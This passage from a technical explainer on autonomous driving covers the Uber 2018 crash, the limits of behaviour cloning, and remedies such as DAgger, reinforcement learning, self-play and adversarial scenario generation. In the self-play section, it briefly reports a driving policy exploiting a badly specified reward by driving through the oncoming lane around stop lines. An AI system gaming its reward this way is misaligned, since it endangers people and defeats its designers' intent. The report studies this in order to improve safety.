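| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
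| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the woman would have moved 4.2 metres sideways in three seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. A tracker that kept her positions regardless of the label could have measured that movement.

Too few training examples of people pushing bicycles may explain why the label kept changing, but better class weights would not have fixed the rest of the software's design. The software treated any "other" object as stationary. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, so it could predict the wrong path even with a stable label. It also did not explicitly account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000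 times without exposing the problem.

The emergency braking rules made things worse. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to react. It did not alert her when this delay began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because of concerns about false alarms.

By then, the system's braking limits meant it could not stop the car in time. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Even without the delay, it would have slowed the car by only about 8 miles an hour before impact. Under the same limits, stopping from 44.6 miles an hour takes about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The sensors had first detected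 the woman 3.5 seconds before the car came within that distance of her. The system was also designed not to use maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

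After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. Uber claimed that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, about two seconds before the last moment the car could have braked in time to stop under the old limits (Fortune, 2019).

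## Why policies copied from human drivers lack evasive manoeuvres

A car that detects a hazard in time still needs a policy that can avoid it. Behaviour cloning is a poor way to teach emergency braking and swerving, because it minimises the average loss over human driving:

L(θ) = E₍ₒ∼d_H₎ [ℓ(π_θ(o), a_H)]

Here d_H is the distribution of situations that arise while a human drives, and a_H is the action the human took. Human drivers therefore determine both the actions the policy copies and the situations in which it learns them. Good drivers leave a gap and slow down early, so d_H contains few emergencies. Once the policy drives, its own mistakes can also take the car into situations outside d_H.

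### How often drivers take evasive action

Naturalistic studies record volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their cars. The largest American study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), followed more than 3,000 drivers from 2010 to 2013. These studies count near-crashes. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, defines a near-crash as an event in which a last-second manoeuvre prevents a crash.

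| Data | Miles | Miles per near-crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2, early count | 35 million | 12,900 | 22,700 |
| SHRP 2, four age groups, later count | 22.3 million | 4,600 | 16,900 |
| 100-Car study | 2 million | 2,600 | 29,400 |

The early count comes from *Overview*, a summary of the study. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5.5 million trips and checked the results by hand. A 2017 update added more than 3,000 events. The second row comes from *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020), which used the larger set. Its sample has many young and old drivers. The 100-Car figures, from *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*, leave out incomplete records. SHRP 2 counts minor events such as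 hitting a kerb as crashes, so its crash rates are not comparable with those from police reports.

At an average of 30 miles an hour, driving 4,600 miles takes about 153 hours. A single two-second evasive action in that time would fill about one frame in 280,000. Even if the policy's loss on those frames were 100 times the average, they would contribute less than 0.04% of the total loss.

Swerves are even rarer than near-crashes. Seacrist and colleagues found that drivers braked without steering in 73% of near-crashes and both braked and steered in 23%. If these proportions hold for all near-crashes, a driver steers to avoid a crash about once every 17,000 to 20,000 miles.

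Selecting recordings from better drivers leaves fewer evasive manoeuvres in the data. Drivers aged 35 to 54 caused 103 near-crashes per million miles, compared with 185 for teenagers. They also caused 83% fewer crashes, so a developer would have good reason to prefer their recordings.

### Recorded evasions can be late, and filters can remove them

Many drivers need an evasive manoeuvre because they noticed the hazard late. *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, by Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues, reviewed 369 crashes that SHRP 2 drivers caused. Recognition errors, such as looking at a phone or not checking the road properly, were the most common type of driver error, at 56%.

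The earlier SHRP 2 study compared crashes and near-crashes in which a distracted driver reacted. Drivers who avoided the crash began braking with more time left before impact. The difference was statistically significant, although only 23 of the crashes had usable radar data.

Late reactions also produce misleading training examples. Suppose the car ahead brakes while the driver looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds. At ten frames a second, the recording contains 15 frames in which the gap is closing and the action to imitate is holding speed. A policy that copied this driver exactly would travel an extra 44 metres at 65 miles an hour before braking. Examples from attentive drivers would reduce the delay but might not remove it.

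Filtering for smooth driving can remove evasive manoeuvres altogether. In the rear-end near-crashes that Seacrist and colleagues studied, the average peak deceleration was about 0.7 g, or 7 metres per second squared. A filter that rejected every clip above 0.5 g would remove most events like these. For *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) collected more than 400 hours of simulated driving and kept 100 after removing simulation failures, duplicates and "edge cases". The paper does not report how many of the discarded hours were edge cases.

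### Averaging two swerves

Even good examples of evasion can combine into a bad policy. Suppose a stalled car blocks the lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to its left and half 2 metres to its right. If the policy outputs a single sideways position a, its average squared loss is

½(a − 2)² + ½(a + 2)² = a² + 4

This loss is lowest at a = 0, which is a path straight into the stalled car. That path has a loss of 4, while either safe path has a loss of 8. If 70% of drivers went left, the output with the lowest loss would be 0.8 metres to the left, which would still hit the car.

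Minimising the unsquared distance to the drivers' paths works better when more drivers swerve to one side, because the loss is then lowest on the majority's path. If drivers split evenly, every position between the two swerves has the same loss, including the one that hits the obstacle. Similarly, if some drivers brake and others swerve, a policy may combine the two, braking too gently and steering too little.

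Models that generate several possible paths can represent both swerves without averaging them, but in practice they may not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, tested a model that turns random noise into a path. Eight paths generated for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average. Paths this similar may be reasonable on an empty road, but they give a planner no alternative when it needs one.

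Imitation also provides no examples of nearby paths to avoid. The same researchers found that, for 85.8% of their training samples, at least one path between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human driver's failed an automated safety evaluation. The evaluation replayed the recorded traffic, so some of those failures might not happen if other drivers could react.

### Small errors compound

Human drivers usually stay near the centre of their lane, so recordings contain few views from 80 centimetres to one side. A policy that drifts that far has to extrapolate, and the resulting errors can make it drift further. The policy can also create emergencies that a human driver would have avoided, for example by approaching a queue too fast. It may therefore need evasive manoeuvres more often than the people it copied.

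Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this effect that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost when the learned policy drives, J(π*) is the cost when the human drives, and T is the number of decisions. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the human in a situation that the human would reach. The bound follows in three steps:

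1. Over T decisions in familiar situations, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε.
2. After the first mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations and get every later decision wrong. If each costs at most 1, the total is at most T.
3. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives T²ε.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has T = 600. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.6%. The bound on the extra cost is 600² / 100,000 = 3.6, equivalent to 3.6 completely wrong decisions per drive on average. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the bound would be 0.006. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples the bound to 14.4.

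The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Each action either matches the human's or doesn't. Steering is continuous, so an engineer has to choose how large a difference counts as a mistake.
- The error rate holds for new human driving as well as for the training set.
- No single decision costs more than 1. If a collision cost 1,000, the bound would be 1,000 times higher.
- The policy may never recover from a mistake.

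The last assumption is often too pessimistic, since a car that drifts 10 centimetres can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most one mistake can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. If an expert could always recover within two seconds, u would be 20 and the extra cost at most 0.12. But in this bound ε measures mistakes in the situations the policy itself reaches, and behaviour cloning does not train on those. If the policy brakes too late for a stationary truck, even an expert may not have time to recover.

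### Causal confusion

A policy can fit human driving closely and still base its actions on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so the network may never brake. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead instead.

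A policy that sees the car's recent motion can learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the road, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. For example, if a driver brakes hard for two seconds, recorded as 20 frames, repeating the previous action is correct in every frame except the first, when braking has to begin. A policy could therefore score 95% on the recording and never start an emergency stop.

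Copying neighbouring cars, the shortcut described earlier, is also a form of causal confusion. A policy that brakes only when the car in front brakes may fail to brake for debris on an empty road.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in which two networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The networks were identical except that only one was given the car's past positions.

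| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in their own tests on simpler tasks, some policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, and others never did.

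Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so their policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It would stop at a light and then fail to restart. The share of trips that failed this way rose as they added training data, and training on 10 hours of data gave better results than training on 100 in most conditions. All the data came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours added little variety.

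Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image only partly solved the problem. In a new town with new weather, it raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one tended to hit other cars and the other often stopped when there was no danger.

### The same faults in current models

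These 2019 experiments used small networks, but closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the faults remain, though the evidence on their causes is weaker. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the poor closed-loop performance of end-to-end models to causal confusion, made worse by noise in the recorded human paths. Its method adds training signals from perception and completes only 48.64% of the tests in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, though this is well above earlier methods. The gain is consistent with the diagnosis, but extra training signals could also help for other reasons.

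Zhang and colleagues trained a model to avoid unsafe paths close to the human driver's, and it scored 30.6 in a closed-loop simulator. DriveWAM, a similar model without that training, scored 27.2. This suggests that the missing negative examples matter, but the two models may differ in other ways.

Late braking also remains a concern for carmakers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy in a learned simulator and in real cars, testing for late deceleration and hazardous lane changes. The simulated and real results were strongly correlated, with absolute values of 0.84 and 0.88. The simulator can therefore help rank versions on these faults, but the comparison does not show whether imitation caused them.

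Closed-loop tests can hide some failures. Sun and colleagues point out that a planner may accelerate when it should yield and still avoid a simulated collision, because the simulated traffic gives way.

### Whether large datasets contain enough recoveries

Supporters of imitation can reply that a large fleet records plenty of evasions, even if they make up a tiny share of its driving. At the later SHRP 2 rate, a million private cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would have about 2.6 million near-crashes a year, roughly 600,000 to 700,000 of them involving steering. Engineers could mine the fleet's data for these events and give them more weight in training.

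Most of these events would be alike. About 70% of the near-crashes caused by drivers aged 35 to 54 were rear-end conflicts. Only 5 per million miles involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 per million involved a possible head-on collision. At these rates, the hypothetical fleet that drives two million miles a week would record about ten near-crashes with pedestrians or cyclists and one possible head-on collision each week. Giving all evasions more weight would therefore mainly teach the policy to brake behind other cars.

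The reply is more convincing for small errors. Drivers constantly correct their position in the lane, and engineers can add more corrections by disturbing the car while an expert drives. Codevilla and colleagues did this with a simulated expert, and the resulting policy completed 97% of trips in the training town on empty roads but only 42% in dense traffic. The recorded corrections may have helped the policy stay on the road, but it did not learn to deal reliably with other road users.

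Larger datasets appear to help, as Waymo's scaling study and a study done with Li Auto found, but neither varied the number of recorded evasions while keeping the rest of the data fixed. It is therefore unclear how many evasions a policy would need in its training data to brake or swerve reliably in an emergency it had not seen.

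## Correcting a copied policy with reinforcement learning, self-play and language-model knowledge

A policy copied from human drivers has few examples of the situations that its own mistakes create. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects those examples. Ross and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their bounds on compounding error. It has four steps:

1. Train the policy on human driving.
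2. Let the policy drive, in simulation or with a safety driver, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what they would do in each one.
4. Add the answers to the training set, retrain and repeat.

The policy then has examples of steering back after it drifts 80 centimetres to one side. It trains in the situations that its own driving leads to, as the lower of the two bounds requires.

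The corrections cover a rare hazard only if the policy meets it while engineers are collecting data. If a hazard occurs once per 10 million miles, 100,000 miles of supervised driving has a 1% chance of including it. Labelling is also awkward because the expert has to choose a steering angle without feeling the car respond. It is easier to get corrections from moments when a safety driver takes over, and a recent method called TakeAD trains on these takeovers.

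In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo created corrections without asking an expert. They shifted the car partway along a recorded path and fitted a smooth path back to the human driver's route. They also added losses for hitting other road users or leaving the road, so training no longer depended only on distance from the human path. However, shifting the car cannot add a fallen rider to a recording.

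### Training more on difficult scenes

Another remedy keeps the human recordings but changes how often the policy trains on each one. Waymo's engineers test new planners by letting them control the car in simulated versions of recorded scenes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used the results to train a difficulty model, which scores how likely a scene is to end in a collision or near miss. They trained it on 5,600 scenes that ended this way and 80,000 that did not.

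They scored more than 5 million ten-second scenes, divided them into ten equal groups by difficulty, and trained an imitation-based planner on different mixtures. The table shows closed-loop failures on 20,000 randomly chosen test scenes. The last column also includes driving off the road.

| Training scenes | Share from hardest tenth | Collisions | Left the route | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
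| All | 10% | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% |
| Easiest tenth | None | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth | 100% | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% |
| Weighted by range of scores | 57% | 1.17% | 1.35% | 3.07% |
| Gradual shift to harder scenes | 10%, rising to 35% | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% |

Ten times as much ordinary driving made no measurable difference. The gradual shift gave the lowest overall failure rate. At training step t, it gives group k a weight of

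w_k(t) = (1 − d_k) · 0.999975ᵗ + d_k

where d_k is the group's average difficulty score. All groups start with equal weight. After 200,000 steps, the hardest supplies about 35% of the training scenes and the easiest about 1%. Training only on the hardest tenth reduced failures in hard scenes, but it made the planner more likely to leave its route or the road in easy ones.

The overall failure rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points, less than twice the standard error of the difference. The difficulty model does not account for how severe a collision would be. Its input is a top-down picture of the road layout and road users' movements, so a flagger may look like any other pedestrian.

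### Labelling unsafe alternatives

Even a recording of a difficult scene shows the policy only what to do. Zhang and colleagues also train the policy on what to avoid. In most training scenes, they found an unsafe path close to the human driver's. Their method, NegWAM, starts with a library of 16,000 paths. For each scene, it selects the paths less than a metre from the human path and runs an automatic safety check on them. Paths that score zero become negative examples, unless they are within 30 centimetres of the human path.

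One added loss pushes the policy's path away from each unsafe path:

loss = max(0, 0.9a − d)

Here a is the average distance between the unsafe path and the human path, and d is the average distance between the unsafe path and the policy's path. If a is 0.8 metres, the loss reaches zero once the policy's path is 0.72 metres from the unsafe one. This loss is therefore zero when the policy copies the human path exactly. A second loss trains the model to rank the human path above the unsafe ones.

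On navhard, a set of difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the original model scored 37.7 out of 100. Extra training without the new losses raised the score to 38.2, and adding both losses raised it to 40.4. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because the benchmark has no separate validation set and the researchers compared settings on navhard itself.

NegWAM's closed-loop results are less encouraging. Its higher overall score in the HUGSIM simulator came entirely from easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. On hard and extreme scenes, where a remedy for rare events matters most, the score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 and from 12.6 to 10.8, respectively.

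The negative labels are also only as accurate as the safety check, which can accept a path that hits an object missing from its data. Checking paths while the car drives may help more than training on unsafe ones. A planner called DriveFuture scores 34.6 on navhard by itself and 55.5 with a separate model that rates candidate paths.

### Adding a reward to imitation

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward for the result and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. It can learn from a simulated collision without a human example of how to avoid it. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from Waymo and Google, combined this with behaviour cloning by maximising

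E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a_H | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward R for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ at each step t of simulated driving. The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. The second term raises the probability that the policy π gives to the human action a_H, and λ sets the balance. In familiar situations, the policy learns from both terms. In positions that no human driver recorded, it learns mainly from the reward:

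R = min(d_vehicle − 1, 0) + clip(d_edge − 1, −2, 0)

Here d_vehicle is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the road edge, which is negative when the car is off the road. The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that stays well inside the road loses 0.6 at each step when it is 0.4 metres from a parked van, and nothing when it is 1.2 metres away.

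This reward tracks danger more closely than path error does, but it still doesn't measure harm. It doesn't depend on speed, and the penalty is 1 for a step spent touching another vehicle but 2 for a step spent a metre off the road. A policy that strictly maximised this reward could therefore choose a collision over a swerve onto the verge.

The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues used Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty model to select hard scenes for training and testing. The table shows how often each method caused a collision or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of scenes. Progress, measured on the unfiltered scenes, is the distance travelled along the route compared with the human driver's.

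| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Unfiltered scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, the best method without a reward. It also made less progress, which may have exposed it to fewer hazards. Dividing each failure rate by progress, a crude correction, narrows the gap to about 32%. On unfiltered scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, although the difference is within the variation between training runs.

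Other runs separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on difficult scenes. Behaviour cloning on all the data failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes. Training only on the hardest tenth of the data reduced the failure rate to 5.79%, while adding the reward and keeping all the data reduced it to 3.72%. Doing both gave the 2.59% in the table.

The other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the ego vehicle. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from the combined method and 40 from closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined method's failures and six of those from closed-loop imitation, another road user hit the ego vehicle after it had departed from the recording. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases. Seven of the combined method's other failures involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, which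 the reward did not penalise directly.

A policy can learn from rewards how to respond to a rare event only if the event occurs in simulation. Here the policy could try new actions in recorded scenes, but a child would run into the road only if one had done so in the recording.

### Self-play

In self-play, one policy controls many simulated road users at once and learns from their encounters with each other. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy this way without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The hypothetical fleet that drives two million miles a week would take almost ten years to cover that distance.

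Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the city of Tartu, Estonia. Each of their simulated vehicles gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses

C(1 + 0.1v)

for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 metres a second, a vehicle with C = 1 loses 3 in a collision. One with C = 0.05 loses only 0.15, less than it gains from a single waypoint. Some simulated drivers are therefore reckless, and the others get far more practice at avoiding them than recordings of careful people would provide.

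GIGAFLOW performs well in simulation. Sisask and colleagues list driving scores of 92 to 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. In simulations based on Waymo's recorded scenes, the policy collided in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.61% when the car replayed the human driver's path. In a longer test, it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). But that test, like the training, used self-play, so the other cars had the same learned habits and the result does not predict how often the policy would crash among people.

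The Tartu policies scored only 17 to 30 on the same CARLA benchmarks. They were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not trained on CARLA's maps, so the gap doesn't show that self-play fails. Some of their mistakes came from exploiting a badly specified reward. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the training penalty did not apply.

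Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. Nobody crashed, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, whereas a human driver there would usually expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter.

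A little human data may make self-play policies drive more like humans. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, added an imitation objective based on 30 minutes of human driving. They report that the resulting policies could coordinate with recorded human movements that were not in the training data. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behaving like a separate model of human driving.

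It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play and how much from practising in closed loop. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled only the ego vehicle in training with one that also controlled up to ten others. The two policies had similar average scores on six closed-loop tests, although the self-play policy trained for twice as many updates.

The simulator limits which rare events self-play can produce. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and gave all its road users the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different dynamics and rewards, which should produce more varied encounters. Debris and bad weather are harder to include. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a camera-based policy in a fast simulator that represents road users as boxes and so cannot show debris, unusual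 obstacles, weather or lighting. The method also uses DAgger, but replaces the human expert with a self-play policy that has more information about the scene. No person has to supply corrections, but the self-play policy has not been trained on hazards that the simulator leaves out.

### Knowledge from language and images

A vision-language model learns from images and text that cover far more than driving, so it may recognise a flagger or a fallen rider even if the fleet has recorded very few. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to write notes for a smaller planner. The model examines images from eight cameras and the car's recent motion. It describes the hazards, rates the risk, suggests a manoeuvre and explains its choice. The planner receives the notes as lists of numbers, along with the images, motion history and route.

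On Waymo's long-tail test, HERMES scored 7.39 on a measure based on human judgements of planned paths. The best of four other planners built on language or vision-language models scored 7.17. The four did not include Poutine, the vision-language planner discussed earlier.

On a separate validation set, HERMES's score fell from 6.81 to 6.21 without the notes, and to 5.51 without the car's motion history. The notes seem to help, but the planner still depends heavily on recent motion, which risks the copycat problem. People had checked the notes for the validation set, so the comparison doesn't show how much unchecked notes would help on the road.

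All these HERMES results are open loop. Tang and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the notes would prevent collisions. They also prepared the notes in advance with a cloud-based model. If a car had to query that model while driving at 65 miles an hour, it would travel 29 metres for each second it waited for an answer.

A correct description can still lead to a bad path. HERMES learns to turn notes into paths from about 2,000 training clips, by minimising the squared distance from the human path. It could therefore average left and right swerves even if the notes correctly described the obstacle. Low path error does not guarantee safety either, since Poutine achieved it and still introduced new threats.

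Other models produce both the reasoning and the path. Tang and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) as combining a chain of causes and effects with the predicted action, and cite reported improvements in its generalization to long-tail conditions. Among newer models that map images and language to actions, DriveVLA-W0 scored 24.4 on navhard and SpanVLA scored 40.1, according to Zhang and colleagues. NegWAM, which builds on a video-generation model and does not write out its reasoning, scored 40.4. Navhard follows each recorded scene with scenes generated in advance, so these scores are not evidence of fully closed-loop driving.

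### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on why the policy fails. An engineer can investigate by replaying failures in simulation and correcting one possible cause at a time. The table gives an invented breakdown of 100 failures in freeway work zones, with each failure counted in the first row that applies.

| Result of the test | Failures | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The policy succeeds if it receives the true position and type of every object | 30 | Rare-object training, or a vision-language model |
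| It succeeds if it starts from the human driver's position | 40 | DAgger or shifted paths |
| It still fails, but similar recordings show good responses | 20 | More training on difficult scenes |
| It still fails, and no recording shows a good response | 10 | A reward in simulation |

An end-to-end model may have no object list to correct, so engineers can instead make the hazard larger or brighter in the simulated images and see whether the policy responds.

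For the third group, training more on difficult scenes requires no new recordings. Adding unsafe alternatives is worthwhile only if it also improves closed-loop results on hard scenes, which NegWAM did not do. For the fourth group, self-play is most useful when the danger comes from another road user, such as a van that cuts in beside the cones, and helps less with an unusual sign or a spilled load. Keeping some human driving in the training is sensible in either case, since the reward-only policy in Lu and colleagues' tests covered only 71% of the human driver's distance.

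Engineers should test the retrained policy in closed loop, using work zones it did not train on and traffic that can react to it. They should also test it on ordinary roads, because too much training on hard scenes can make it drive worse there. If a hazard is missing from both the recordings and the simulator, a vision-language model may still recognise it, but the policy cannot practise a response until someone adds it to the simulator.

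## Generating rare scenarios in simulation

Engineers can add a missing hazard to a simulator in four main ways. They can edit a recorded drive, use an optimiser to steer another road user into the policy's path, rebuild real footage as a 3D scene, or generate sensor data with a learned world model. Many systems combine these methods.

### Editing a recorded drive

In the earlier freeway example, a van is 40 metres behind in the left lane and the cones are about five seconds ahead. If the van is closing at 4 metres a second, it will still be 20 metres behind when the ego vehicle reaches the cones, so the human driver moves left in front of it. If an engineer raises the closing speed to 12 metres a second, the van draws level after 3.3 seconds, and the recorded lane change would probably cause a crash. Combining ten closing speeds, ten starting gaps and ten cone positions would turn this one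 drive into 1,000 scenarios.

The edited drives need new labels, because behaviour cloning on the recorded ones would still teach the original lane change. An engineer can get new labels from a planner that is given every object's position, or train with a reward instead. An end-to-end model also needs new camera images, since the recorded ones show the van in its old position. All 1,000 versions have the same road, van and weather, so they add much less variety than 1,000 separate drives.

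### An adversarial loop, step by step

Most random edits to a recorded scene are harmless, so adversarial methods search for edits that make the current policy fail. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses motion-prediction models to give another vehicle in the scene a path that endangers the policy's car. It trains the policy on the altered scene, then generates new attacks of this kind against the improved policy. The paper reports safer driving on held-out recordings, with and without attacks, but only in the MetaDrive simulator.

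Attacking a camera-based planner is more expensive, because every attempt needs new video. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, get around this by attacking a simplified copy. They keep the layers that choose a path and replace the camera-processing layers with a small network A, which works from b, the true positions of lanes and road users. They train A to minimise

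λ₁‖A(b) − c‖² + λ₂‖π̂(b) − y‖²

Here c is the original planner's internal description of the scene, y is the path it chooses and π̂(b) is the copy's path. The λ values set the balance between matching the description and matching the path. The attack then has five steps:

1. Choose another vehicle in a recorded scene. Adjust its acceleration and steering by gradient descent so that it meets the ego vehicle, whose path the copy replans as the attacker moves. Penalise attacks that leave the road, hit other vehicles or require unrealistic manoeuvres.
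2. Repeat the search up to 60 times, sorting the attacks by approach angle and timing so that they don't all exploit the same weakness. Keep the one that comes closest to the ego vehicle.
3. Hold the attacker's path fixed and look for an escape. Discard the scene if no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay.
4. Render 50 of the surviving scenes as six-camera video.
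5. Retrain the original planner's path-choosing layers on these scenes, using the escapes as labels, along with ordinary driving.

Seyam and colleagues tested two end-to-end planners on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that stages conflicts with other vehicles in 3D reconstructions of real streets. For each planner, the search took about 30 hours on one graphics processor and the rendering took 70. The team estimates that rendering every attempt would have taken about 4,300 hours. The table shows collision rates after retraining on 50 scenes of each type.

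| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from a shifted position | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at either planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Planners improved most when trained on scenes aimed at their own weaknesses, but better labels explain part of DiffusionDrive's gain. When Seyam and colleagues labelled the scripted hazards with their own escape paths, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, the same rate as after training on attacks against the other planner. The further drop to 19.2% with attacks against DiffusionDrive itself is better evidence that targeting helps, although the 19.2% figure varied by several points between training runs.

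The copy was an imperfect stand-in, predicting only 54% of DiffusionDrive's collisions on ordinary test scenes. Of the 50 rendered attacks on each planner, 32 made SparseDrive crash and 26 made DiffusionDrive crash. Open-loop measures of ordinary driving changed little. Both planners improved on staged conflicts, each with one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so the improvement doesn't show that either planner handles real emergencies better.

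*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make nearby cars drive dangerously around the policy being trained. During training in CARLA, the software picks a nearby car and a manoeuvre, such as a sudden brake or a cut-in. The model rewrites the car's path to include the manoeuvre, and a controller smooths the path so that a car could follow it. Averaged over three simulated towns, the resulting policy crashed in 34% of difficult trips, compared with 57% for a policy trained with CAT.

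That comparison favours VILTA, because VILTA also generated the attacks in the difficult test trips. With ordinary simulated traffic, the VILTA policy crashed in 21% of trips and the CAT policy in 29%, but the CAT policy had fewer collisions per kilometre. The results varied widely between runs, and there were no tests on recorded traffic or real roads.

### Rebuilding real footage

A reconstruction starts from a real event. According to *OpenLongTail*, NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim combines a drive's camera images, positions and object tracks into a 3D scene, typically made of millions of small coloured blobs called Gaussians. The simulator can then render the street from positions the original car never occupied. A separate model of the ground and lanes lets it detect collisions and departures from the road.

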